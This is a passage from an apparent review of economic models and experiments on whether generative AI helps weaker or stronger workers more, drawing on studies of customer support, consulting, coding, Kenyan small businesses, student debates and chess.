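By this reasoning, when an AI tool takes over the hardest part of a field's work, the skill for that part is no longer scarce, so more people can enter the field and each should expect to earn less. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) calls such tools "expertise-leveling" and concludes that they can either raise or lower the value of human skill.

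Autor and Thompson assume that all expertise lies on a single ladder, so that anyone who can do a hard task can do every easier one. Their model therefore excludes people who have good judgment but draft badly, and can't show a tool revealing their talent. They also assume that one worker must do all the tasks left in a job, and that customers buy a lot more when a service gets cheaper. They concede that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen simply because firms needed only so much accounting.

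Two pairs of economists have applied these ideas to AI and reached opposite conclusions about wages. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) assume AI can make people faster at a task, take it over, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. They used an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay, and had language models rate what AI would do to each task. In their middle scenario, average wages rise by 28% and the 90–10 wage ratio, the pay of someone near the top of the distribution divided by that of someone near the bottom, falls by 24%. Nearly all of this narrowing comes from simplification, which lets less skilled people compete for jobs they previously lacked the skills for.

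The result depends on who uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting it, which is highest for less skilled workers, the ratio falls by 15% and the rise in average wages shrinks to 0.3%. They built simplification into the model because experiments had found larger gains among weaker workers, so the model estimates the effect on pay if those findings hold across the economy, but doesn't independently confirm them. Wages also become more equal partly because skill is worth less. Verbal skill loses the most value, and people learn less on the job because their tasks are easier. The wage gap could therefore narrow even as the number of highly skilled people falls.

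In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) describe how AI can raise wages by making workers more productive, but also lower them by making qualified workers less scarce. They used a language model to rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, and estimated how much time AI would save in each occupation and how many more people would qualify to enter it. A nurse practitioner with AI guidance, for example, could do parts of a diagnosis that once required a physician. Lower entry barriers alone reduce wage inequality between occupations. In a version of their economic model with retraining costs, the reduction is about 9% in the long run, with four fifths of it occurring within nine years. But AI saves the most time in occupations that already demand the most expertise, which raises pay at the top. This productivity effect is larger, so wage inequality between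 occupations rises on balance.

The two models differ mainly on productivity. Althoff and Reichardt find that gains from speed and automation are spread roughly evenly across the wage distribution, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger find them concentrated among the well paid. The models also cover different kinds of inequality. Hosseini and Lichtinger leave out inequality within occupations, which AI could reduce while increasing inequality between occupations. They also hold the set of tasks and occupations fixed and don't model how quickly people adopt AI. Both papers rely on language models' ratings of what AI will do, which nobody can yet check properly.

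According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, very few people are just short of the expertise that the most demanding occupations require. Even a large cut in the requirement therefore lets in only a few newcomers, and the people already in those occupations remain scarce while AI makes them more productive.

### AI that advises and AI that works alone

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) show that whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more may depend on how independently it works. People in their model differ in the share of problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers", whose time is limited.

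An AI that only gives advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. If it can solve half of all problems, a person who could solve a fifth alone can now solve half, while a person who could already solve 90% gains nothing from it. An AI that can do the work itself is more useful to experts, because it gives them cheap staff. Suppose that each AI agent takes on one problem and has a 50% chance of solving it, and that helping with an unsolved problem takes a quarter of an expert's time. One expert can then support eight agents, which on average pass on four problems. If the expert can solve 90% of problems, the team's output is 7.2 units, counting each solved problem as one unit. If the expert can solve 60%, it is 4.8. When computing power is plentiful, hiring the eight agents costs 4 units, which leaves the first expert with 3.2 and the second with 0.8. The first expert earns four times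 as much as the second but can solve only one and a half times as many problems.

Whether AI that can work alone helps the least knowledgeable workers depends on how much it knows. If it knows only as much as ordinary workers, the least knowledgeable lose out, because they compete with it and the best solvers supervise it instead of helping them. If it knows as much as the solvers, the least knowledgeable gain cheap help, and the less able solvers move back into routine work. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a rule that limited AI to giving advice would reduce inequality but also lower output.

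Two of the model's assumptions remove most of the obstacles to latent talent. Everyone can see exactly how much everyone else knows, so nobody goes unrecognised. There is always more work available than people and machines can take on, so nobody has to find an opportunity. The model so explains who gains only among people whose ability is already known.

### Technology as an amplifier

An older argument comes from projects that took computers and the internet to poor communities. Toyama (2011) argues in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that technology multiplies what people and institutions already can and want to do, but can't make up for missing ability or intention. Toyama imagines giving a university researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village the same internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because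 of education, social ties, confidence and organising ability.

Toyama argues that technology widens existing gaps because people differ in their access to it, their capacity to use it and what they want from it. Handing out computers deals only with access. When villages got computers, young men mostly used them for games and films, which disappointed visitors who had hoped for language lessons. Toyama doesn't blame the young men, since well-paid office workers also want entertainment after a long day, and many of the villagers had done 14 hours of manual labour.

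Generative AI contradicts part of this thesis. In the drafting example, a level-5 tool more than doubles the weak worker's output and does nothing for the strong one, which a pure amplifier could not do. Toyama was writing about tools that delivered information or connected people but left the drafting to the user. Once the AI drafts better than both workers, however, it multiplies their judgement, as Toyama says.

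Toyama's thought experiment also holds up better than his general claim. A farmer with a chatbot could now send a fluent appeal in good English, but the researcher would still know more people with money and have a university's name on the letter. The chatbot doesn't supply those resources or that recognition. Differences in what people want resemble the exposure step, since someone who has never met an inventor may never think to ask an AI how to become one. But Toyama assumes that people bring their capacity to the technology, and that would be wrong if the tool could also teach them and they kept what they learned.

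## In which experiments did AI narrow the gap between workers?

Most experiments so far have found that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. For their Argentine study, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 members of the public, aged 25 to 45, in late 2025. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of a university or technical course, if any. The 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half.

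Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about trouble at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a short report with text, a chart and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and good replies earned gift cards worth up to about $18. Randomly chosen participants could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1 and had the report loaded. Another language model graded every reply ten times, giving two thirds of the marks for content and one third for writing. Two economics students also marked a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their marks agreed closely with the model's.

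| Argentine experiment | Less educated, no AI | Less educated, with AI | More educated, no AI | More educated, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (SD) | 0 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Found the root cause | 50% | 84% | 65% | 88% |
| Minutes taken | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Follow-up questions, AI removed for all (SD) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

AI raised scores by 1.242 SD among less educated people and by 0.834 SD among more educated people, cutting the absolute gap between them by three-quarters, to 0.139 SD. The remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance, although Cruces and colleagues consider it economically meaningful. Less educated people with AI also did far better than more educated people without it. A ratio of the two groups' scores would be meaningless because the zero point, the average score of less educated people without AI, is arbitrary.

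Only 13% of the less educated people and 21% of the more educated people who had AI reached the top band of scores, so the gap didn't close just because AI pushed everyone close to full marks. The gap closed by about three quarters in both content and writing, which suggests that the assistant supplied part of the diagnosis as well as tidying people's prose. In the drafting example, that would count as judgement. The true gains may be a little larger than the measured ones, since about 13% of the people without the assistant seem to have broken the rules and used another AI tool.

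### What people did with the assistant, and what they kept

The researchers recorded every conversation with the assistant and found that both groups used it about equally. Participants sent almost three messages each on average, asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task, and in two thirds of cases told the assistant to write the reply.

More educated people gave the AI more detailed instructions about how to think the problem through, and were somewhat more likely to open with a specific request and to work in an orderly sequence. Less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the AI's text unchanged, while more educated people more often mixed it with their own. Differences in use account for almost half of the variation in scores among people who used the assistant. This is a correlation, and people who write good prompts may simply be better at the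 task, but it fits the idea that judgement still matters when AI does the drafting.

After they submitted their replies, all the participants lost access to the assistant. They then had to explain the problem's root cause to the boss, who supposedly hadn't read the email yet, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the problem. Less educated people who had used AI did 0.17 SD better on these questions than those who had not. The gap between the education groups was 0.30 SD among people who had worked without AI and 0.20 SD among those who had worked with it, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The experiment therefore shows that the gap narrowed while people were using AI, but it is unclear whether the gap in unassisted performance narrowed at all.

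How much people retained seems to depend on how much of their own effort they put in. Cruces and colleagues split the participants who had asked the assistant for help with most of the task by whether they had spent more or less time than the typical participant with AI. Both groups submitted equally good replies. On follow-up questions minutes later, the slower group scored 0.73 SD and the faster group 0.07 SD, so the faster group could barely repeat the excellent explanations they had submitted. Participants weren't randomly assigned to take longer, and the slower ones may have been more conscientious to begin with, although the difference remained after adjusting for education, age and work experience. The follow-up also tested what people remembered about one problem, so it doesn't show whether they would solve the next one better. Some experiments on learning have found that people who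 rely on AI do worse once they lose it.

### Earlier studies, with older models

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. From autumn 2020, before ChatGPT came out, the company gave agents an assistant that suggested replies in real time, which they could use, edit or ignore. The assistant, the oldest tool in this research, ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT that its makers had trained further on the company's own chats, with the best agents' work flagged.

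The company could train only a few agents at a time, so some got the tool months before others. The researchers compared each agent's speed before and after getting the tool, and accounted for other changes by looking at colleagues who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. But the 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot gained about as much.

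On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more customer problems per hour. Agents in the bottom fifth for skill resolved 36% more, or about half a problem an hour, while the top fifth gained nothing. The gap between them narrowed both in absolute terms and as a ratio. New agents who had the tool from the start took two months to reach a speed that others reached after eight to ten months. They were also less likely to quit.

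Experiments on software developers provide weaker support. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The tool was GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 suggested the next piece of code as people typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests, which are code changes submitted for colleagues to check, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

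At Microsoft, the only company with data on this, developers who had joined recently gained 39% and longer-serving ones 13%. Junior staff gained 40% and senior staff 7%. The data are so noisy that chance could have produced these differences. When Cui and colleagues divided developers by their output before the experiment, the closest measure of skill, the gap was smaller: less productive developers gained 33% and more productive ones 24%. Newer developers were also more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it, so part of any narrowing between newcomers and veterans may come from who chose to use the tool.

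Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use an early ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher, an average gain of 0.45 SD. Lichtinger notes that the quality gain was significantly larger for people who had scored low at the start. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization, warn that people in such experiments may get much of their extra speed by pasting in AI text with few changes. If so, the gap between writers narrows partly because they submit similar text.

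The best-known of these studies took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which accepts about 1% of applicants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026) studied 758 of its consultants, using the April 2023 version of GPT-4. The consultants first took a test without AI, and were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson on prompting.

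About half the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 30% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the opening test improved by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%.

The 43% and 17% figures probably exaggerate the narrowing, though weaker consultants may well have gained more. Both figures come only from consultants who had AI, so part of the weaker half's improvement may reflect bad luck on the opening test. That test was also a poor guide to skill, since a consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main task.

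The remaining consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers wrote this case so that the spreadsheet pointed to the wrong answer and only a careful reading of the interview notes revealed the right one. GPT-4, given the same material, got it wrong. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the lesson in prompting. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

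The researchers designed this single case so that a particular model would fail, and today's models may well solve it. Today's models will still fail on other problems, and the consultants couldn't tell in advance which problems the AI could solve. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and can't solve a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

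### Why weaker workers gained more

In customer support, the tool passed on what the best agents do. Good agents ask more questions before diagnosing a problem and notice when a customer is losing patience. Danielle Li, quoted in Eastwood's *Workers with less experience gain the most from generative AI*, said that learning to read customers' frustration "can take getting yelled at for six months". From the first day, the assistant showed new agents replies modelled on those of experienced colleagues.

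The text of the chats supports this explanation. After the rollout, low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones, and agents outside the United States wrote more fluent English. The best agents had little to learn from suggestions based on their own work. They solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems and got slightly lower ratings, perhaps because accepting a suggestion was easier than thinking of a better reply. These declines also narrowed the gap a little.

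Support agents who followed the assistant's suggestions most closely in their first month gained about 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. When software failures cut off the suggestions, agents still worked faster than they had before they got the assistant, especially if they had used it for longer and followed it closely. The agents had used the assistant for months, whereas the Argentine participants had about ten minutes, which may explain why the agents show clearer signs of learning.

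A general chatbot has no record of a firm's best employees, and it helps mainly by supplying skills that weaker workers lack. Cruces and colleagues argue that less educated people gained more because the assistant organised information and wrote it up, two tasks that had held them back more than they held back more educated people. The drafting example shows the same pattern when the AI is only moderately good.

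In both cases, AI gives the worker a good version of something other people already know how to do. That could help a lot if the worker never had an experienced colleague to copy. But the AI depends on people to keep producing good examples. The best support agents followed the suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if top agents write fewer original replies, later versions of the tool may be worse at new problems.

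### Newer tools and reviews of the evidence

Research on newer tools and reviews that pool many studies provide less evidence about who gains. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 23 studies of AI coding assistants and reports an average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations. This average doesn't show whether beginners or experts gained more. But gains were larger in controlled experiments than in companies and open-source projects, so the effects in the Argentine experiment may be larger than they would be at work.

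AI agents may make the user's experience matter more. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), industrial robotics developers worked with and without an agent on two days. The agent didn't help them finish more tasks, work faster or write programs that worked better. The researchers had expected these gains and concluded that the developers' inexperience with agents was a major reason they didn't appear. By the second day, code written with the agent was closer in quality and readability to code written without it, but still mostly worked less well.

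If using AI is itself a skill, a little teaching could narrow the gap further. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that gains depended on how good people were at working with AI, and that light training reduced the spread of results without lowering the average. The kind of training seems to matter, though. In the BCG experiment, the consultants who had a lesson in prompting did worst on the brand problem, because they had learned how to get more out of GPT-4 when they needed to doubt it.

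Merola and colleagues conclude from a wider range of studies that AI tends to narrow gaps on simple tasks but can widen them in complex work that depends on judgement, particularly when users can't tell whether its output is right. AI did not narrow the gap among the Kenyan business owners, student debaters or experienced programmers. The Argentine task falls in between because it required analysis, but the report contained everything participants needed and the problem had a root cause they could find.

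### What the experiments leave out

Lichtinger accepts that AI narrows gaps within a task but doubts that we can learn much about inequality from this. One reason is that everybody in these experiments does the same work, whereas a new lawyer and a partner do different work. AI is good at the routine writing and analysis that junior staff do, so a tool that lets a newcomer write as well as a veteran may also make the newcomer's job less secure. The experiments also can't measure inequality between occupations, which Hosseini and Lichtinger expect AI to increase.

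The Argentine study doesn't answer this objection, since its participants all replied to the same kind of email. Cui and colleagues' study of developers answers part of it. They measured people doing their own jobs, with the tasks that came with their seniority, and the juniors still seemed to gain more. But they compared developers only with other developers.

The Argentine study largely answers the objection that firms have already selected the workers. The people in BCG's weaker half each beat about 99 other applicants, so a result about them is little evidence about someone who never went to university. Cruces and colleagues reached people with much more varied schooling and found the same narrowing under several definitions of "less educated". Their participants had still signed up with a survey company and persisted to the end, and about a third of those eligible did not finish.

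Whether AI narrows a gap also depends on the task. Cruces and colleagues designed their task to be hard for less educated people without AI. They cite a British experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, with a representative sample of working-age people, in which education made no difference to performance without AI, so there was no education gap for AI to narrow.

Lichtinger's other main objection is that the experiments study AI as an assistant, so they don't measure the loss of jobs that firms never advertise because AI can do the work alone. In separate research, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI later employed far fewer junior staff than other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The size of this problem is in dispute, because Merola and colleagues report that Danish records covering the whole labour market show almost no effect on jobs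 or pay.

AI can widen the gap between workers even when it replaces only part of their job. Merola and colleagues describe a telemarketing experiment in which AI found the potential customers and people did the persuading. The more skilled sellers did better, but the less skilled ones could do worse because the AI had taken over the easy part and left them with a higher share of difficult cases. Participants in the Argentine study did not face that risk because they kept the whole task and had the assistant to help them.

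Saving time in an experiment also does not necessarily mean producing more at work. In a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, summarised by Merola and colleagues, people who used AI on the job saved 3.8% of their working time on average. Those who saved more time did not produce much more, and workers spent a good part of the saved time on leisure at work.

Few of the tasks required workers to come up with anything new. The customer-support assistant helped most with problems that agents rarely encountered, but the company had seen those problems before, and the software made no suggestion when it had too little data. The shoe task came closest to requiring invention. Product and industrial design students rated the ideas of people who used AI 12% to 14% more creative than the others, without knowing that anyone had used AI. However, they rated each idea separately, and Merola and colleagues warn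 that people who rely on AI suggestions tend to converge on similar ideas.

In an experiment by a researcher who commented on Lichtinger's article, AI narrowed the gap by improving the work of low performers and worsening that of high performers, who already knew something about the subject and struggled to fit the extra information in. The researcher also says that AI is more likely to be right about well-defined problems and that its answers to them are easier to check, whereas on messy problems users have to sort through a lot of plausible material.

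## In which experiments did the stronger users gain more, and why?

The best evidence that AI can widen a gap comes from small business owners, who face messy problems every week. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, perhaps with a poultry farm or a fast-food stall. Nine in ten made between about $15 and $340 a month.

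The researchers gave a random half of the owners free use of an adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. It replied with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to read more about any of them. The researchers warned these owners that the adviser could be wrong. The other half received links to business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. All the owners reported their revenue and profit three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began.

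The adviser's estimated average effect was a gain of 0.05 SD, which chance could easily produce. The data are hard to square with an average gain above 0.16 SD, whereas earlier experiments on business writing had found gains of up to about 0.4 SD. But performance fell by 0.09 SD among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median and rose by 0.19 SD among the rest. The published version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports these effects as the loss of nearly 10% and the possible gain of over 15% mentioned earlier. The gap between the two groups widened in both absolute and relative terms.

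The loss is better established than the gain. The researchers committed in advance to splitting the owners by earlier performance, and the loss remains statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons they made. The plausible range for the gain runs from slightly below zero to about twice the estimate, because a few strong businesses earn far more than the others and make the average noisy.

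### Choosing among suggestions

The two groups used the adviser in much the same way. Weaker owners sent it about 19 messages on average and stronger ones about 16, on similar topics. Otis and colleagues trained software to guess from an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak, but it did no better than chance, and it also failed when they gave it the adviser's replies. Neither group ignored the advice, since words from the replies tended to turn up later in the owners' accounts of what they had changed.

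The difference seems to come from which suggestions they acted on. Owners received about 24 on average and could try only a few. Stronger owners who had the adviser described their changes with about 20% more uncommon words, such as "headphones" and "rabbit", which suggests that the changes suited their particular business. Examples include using solar power during blackouts and renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café (a shop that sells internet access). Weaker owners turned to generic measures. In the appendix to the published version, Otis and colleagues report that about 53% of weaker owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of those without it. Such measures cut income and add costs if they don't bring in enough extra customers.

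The appendix also reproduces conversations with one owner from each group. A milk seller from the weaker group had raised prices after the supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser listed five ideas and the seller picked flexible pricing, then asked what else to sell and picked other dairy products. The seller couldn't find a reliable supplier, customers didn't like the new products, and the yoghurt failed. A fast-food owner from the stronger group, who worked beside a busy minibus terminus, objected that a more distinctive menu would cost more to make and that customers on low incomes might not pay for it. The adviser then proposed cheaper options, such as unusual dishes made from local ingredients and a loyalty scheme with paper punch cards.

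These are two of several hundred conversations, and the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence that the gap widened. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the weaker owners' losses to their asking about harder problems, but they later dropped that explanation. Their figures on discounts and advertising also raise doubts. Among stronger owners without the adviser, 55% mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the 53% of weaker owners with it. Discounts and advertising are therefore unlikely to be bad for business in general. Perhaps the weaker owners adopted measures that work only for a shop with more customers or higher margins.

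Earlier profit also reflects both an owner's judgement and how much money they had. For example, an owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out. We can't tell from the experiment whether the stronger owners chose better or could simply afford better options. Helping people with latent talent would require better advice in the first case and a loan in the second.

### Answers that users can't hand in

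In most of the experiments in which weaker workers gained more, people could submit what the AI wrote. *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) tested a task where they couldn't, live debate. In spring 2023, 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities held short one-on-one debates on economic policy, such as whether the state should set rents. Everyone debated once without AI. A random half then got 20 minutes of training on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 at the time) and used it to prepare for the remaining debates, while the other half could use only the ordinary internet. Three expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored a recording of each debate.

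ChatGPT raised debate scores by about 2% on average, which could easily be chance. But students on merit scholarships gained about 12%, and the others less than 2%. Roldán-Monés argues that abler students get more out of the same tool because a debater has to understand the material, pick out what is useful and answer an opponent's unexpected arguments. The judges' marks fit this explanation. Students without scholarships improved only in the clarity of their position, which depends mostly on structure that a debater can take almost directly from ChatGPT. Scholarship students improved on the other criteria, including the credibility of their evidence and their rebuttals.

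This result rests on very few students, since only about 21 had scholarships and about nine of those used ChatGPT. Among students who didn't use it, scholarship holders scored no higher than the rest (30.2 points against 30.5, out of 50). A scholarship was therefore a poor guide to debating skill, and ChatGPT created a new gap between the two groups. Splitting students by their scores in the first debate tests the effect of skill more directly, and again the top half gained and the bottom half did not. But Roldán-Monés gives the gain for the top half as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another.

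Chess players can't copy from AI either, since using a computer during a game is cheating. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 people for over five years on Lichess, a free website where players can have an AI grade every move of a finished game and show the best move. About 29% of players used this feedback on at least one of their first 50 games. They improved more than the rest, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for keen players both asking for more feedback and improving more anyway.

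Stronger players used the AI feedback more often and more productively, and the skill gap between players widened. Riedl and Bogert argue that reviewing a defeat takes motivation because people prefer flattering feedback. They attribute the wider gap to AI, but that is harder to establish than the fact that the gap widened. If the feedback had no effect on average, it may have helped only strong players, or strong players may have pulled ahead mainly because they practised more.

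### Answers that users have to check

Programmers can paste AI-written code straight into a project, but the code may be wrong. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) used software trained to recognise AI-written code to examine more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers to public Python projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Beginners relied on AI most. American developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

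The researchers then compared each American developer's output in quarters when they used more and less AI. Among senior developers, using AI for 29% of their code, the American average at the end of 2024, was associated with 6.2% more contributions. They also tried more new combinations of libraries (ready-made code that programmers build on), which suggests they were moving into unfamiliar kinds of work. Early-career developers showed no significant gain on either measure. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand the AI's code and spot its mistakes. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti says in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. That slightly overstates the finding, because there may still be an effect too small or too noisy to detect.

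The GitHub study's result seems to contradict the Microsoft experiment, in which junior developers appeared to gain more from GitHub Copilot than senior ones. Both findings are uncertain, because chance could have produced the differences at Microsoft and the GitHub study is not an experiment. A developer who starts an exciting project may write more code and use more AI in the same quarter, without one causing the other. The GitHub study also counts contributions without measuring their quality.

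Both could be true because the settings differ. At Microsoft, managers decide what junior developers work on and colleagues check their code, so other people may supply the judgement that a beginner lacks. On a public project, newcomers often have to find something worth doing and judge for themselves whether the AI has done it properly. Public projects are closer to the situation of someone trying to contribute from outside an organisation.

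### Is skill in using AI another advantage?

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Bharat Anand and Lihi Idan measured this kind of judgement more directly. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying large language models, the AI behind chatbots. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. Everyone then sat an exam with one page of notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%.

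Anand and Idan found that "AI interaction competence" predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and earlier knowledge of the subject did not. They define this competence as the ability to write precise requests, filter and check the replies, and refine them over several exchanges. Students who knew little at the start gained more than the others, but only if they had this skill.

The measure is a weak point. Anand and Idan describe it in one place as students' self-ratings in a survey, and in another as something the researchers inferred from students' behaviour. If students rated themselves, it may partly capture confidence. Uneven dropout also weakened the comparison between the two groups, since 20 students without ChatGPT left before the final exam, compared with nine who had it.

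Even if school grades don't predict who gains from AI, there are reasons to doubt that skill in using it offers a fresh start to people whom schools failed. Students with more of the skill also tended to know more about the subject already (the skill had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on the opening test), and all of them had got into university. Among the Argentine adults, whose schooling varied far more, the more educated gave the AI more detailed instructions.

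Familiarity with chatbots does not seem to be the main reason. About a third of the Kenyan owners already used ChatGPT every week, and Otis and colleagues found no sign that the adviser affected them differently. Much of what looks like skill in using AI may be knowledge of the subject. The fast-food owner could reject the idea of a costlier menu because they knew what people at that terminus would pay. People acquire this kind of knowledge through experience, schooling and contacts, and the last two depend heavily on family background. But none of these studies compared people's skill with AI by their parents' income or education, so we don't know how closely family background and skill with AI are linked.

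Anand and Idan also tested a simple way to help the novices who were using ChatGPT. They gave some of them a concept map, a one-off guide to the essential topics and the order in which to study them.

| Novices who studied with ChatGPT | Average exam score | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 38% | 22 points |
| ChatGPT and an extra hour a day | 37% | 22 points |
| ChatGPT and a concept map | 45% | 14 points |

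Scores were higher on average and varied less, and students with the least skill in using AI seemed to benefit most from the map. An extra hour of study a day had no effect. But the groups were small, and both the higher average and the larger benefit for less skilled users are only borderline significant. The researchers wrote both the map and the exam, so the map may have steered novices to the topics the exam covered.

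Anand and Idan recommend short training courses in using AI, but they didn't test one. The map showed beginners what there was to know about the subject, not how to use ChatGPT. They couldn't have asked ChatGPT about topics they had never heard of. A teacher or an experienced friend normally gives this kind of overview.

### What separates the two sets of results?

Several features might explain why AI helps weaker people more in some studies and stronger people more in others. The classification below is rough and leaves out the Texas students because their gains didn't depend on their grades.

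| Setting | Who gained more | Problem well defined? | Answer usable as it stands? | Answer usually right? | Live interaction? | Tested by reality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Weaker agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argentine business email | Less educated people | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Consultants' shoe launch | Weaker consultants | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
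| Kenyan businesses | Stronger owners | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Student debates | Abler students | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Public Python projects | Senior developers | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Chess | Stronger players | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two results don't fit the most common explanation, which is that AI narrows gaps on well-defined problems and widens them on open-ended ones. Chess is very well defined, yet the gap between players widened. The weaker consultants gained more at inventing a shoe and planning its launch, which is fairly open-ended.

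Who gains more may depend on whether the AI can help at the moment the person needs it. The debaters had used ChatGPT to prepare and then had to speak for themselves. Customer-support agents had an assistant that suggested the next reply while the customer was waiting, and it narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker agents. Roldán-Monés stresses live, unpredictable interaction, but the support agents also dealt with live customers all day.

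Readers may reward a fluent report whose advice is wrong, as the graders did in the consultants' brand problem, but customers who dislike a new yoghurt don't buy it. This difference could explain why a study of real businesses found losses that studies of business writing did not. It can't explain the results in customer support, where outcomes depended on real customers over many months and the weakest agents still gained most.

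A better explanation is whether people can use the AI's answer as it stands. In all three settings where weaker people gained more, they could pass on what the AI wrote with little change. Programming doesn't fit this, since beginners can paste in code too. The Texas experiment doesn't fit neatly either, because nobody could copy an answer into the exam, yet students with low grades gained as much as those with high ones.

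The stronger programmers gained more because they could tell whether the AI's code was good, and beginners couldn't. This doesn't explain the chess result, because the AI is far better than any human player and there is nothing to check.

These last two conditions explain the results better together than separately. Weaker people gained more where the AI's answer was both usually right and usable without changes, and stronger people gained more where either condition was missing. In terms of the drafting example, an AI that meets both conditions supplies the judgement as well as the draft. If the answer may be wrong, the user has to judge it, and if it isn't usable without changes, the user has to turn it into a better speech, a busier shop or a stronger game. The Microsoft experiment still doesn't fit, since Copilot's code needed checking too. With only seven studies, a rule worked out after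 seeing the results can also fit by luck.

Riedl and Bogert raise another difference, which the table leaves out. Most experiments assign people a task and a tool, so they can't measure the effect of letting people choose whether to use AI and what for. The chess players, the Kenyan owners and the developers on GitHub made those choices themselves, so differences in motivation and in what people thought to ask could affect the results. Choice doesn't always favour stronger users, though. At Microsoft, newer developers were more likely to take up Copilot.

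Inventing, research and starting a company look more like the settings where stronger people gained, because a product idea is rarely usable as it stands and it may take years to find out whether it was right. The Kenyan owners asked about ideas for new businesses more than anything else, but they all had a business already, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI adviser would lead more people, or different people, to start one.

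### What more capable AI might change

If the weaker Kenyan owners lost money because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad, a newer adviser that makes fewer bad suggestions should help them most. The researchers told their adviser to learn about each business before offering strategies, but it went straight to a numbered list every time the milk seller wrote to it. A better model might first ask about margins and suppliers, and warn against a discount the seller can't afford.

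Newer AI can also do more of the work. One Kenyan business owner with a website asked where to get a payment system that would detect payments and issue receipts. In 2023 a chatbot could explain the options, but an agent can now build much of such a system, so someone who can't program can use the answer. On the evidence so far, that should favour weaker users, at least on problems that software can solve, unlike stock, rent or a bad location.

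When AI makes fewer mistakes, users have less to check, but the remaining errors may be subtle enough that only an expert would notice them, and people who have repeatedly seen the AI get it right may stop checking. Similarly, in the model by Benzell and Myers, a gap that closes while AI is moderately good can reopen if people still have to supply the judgement.

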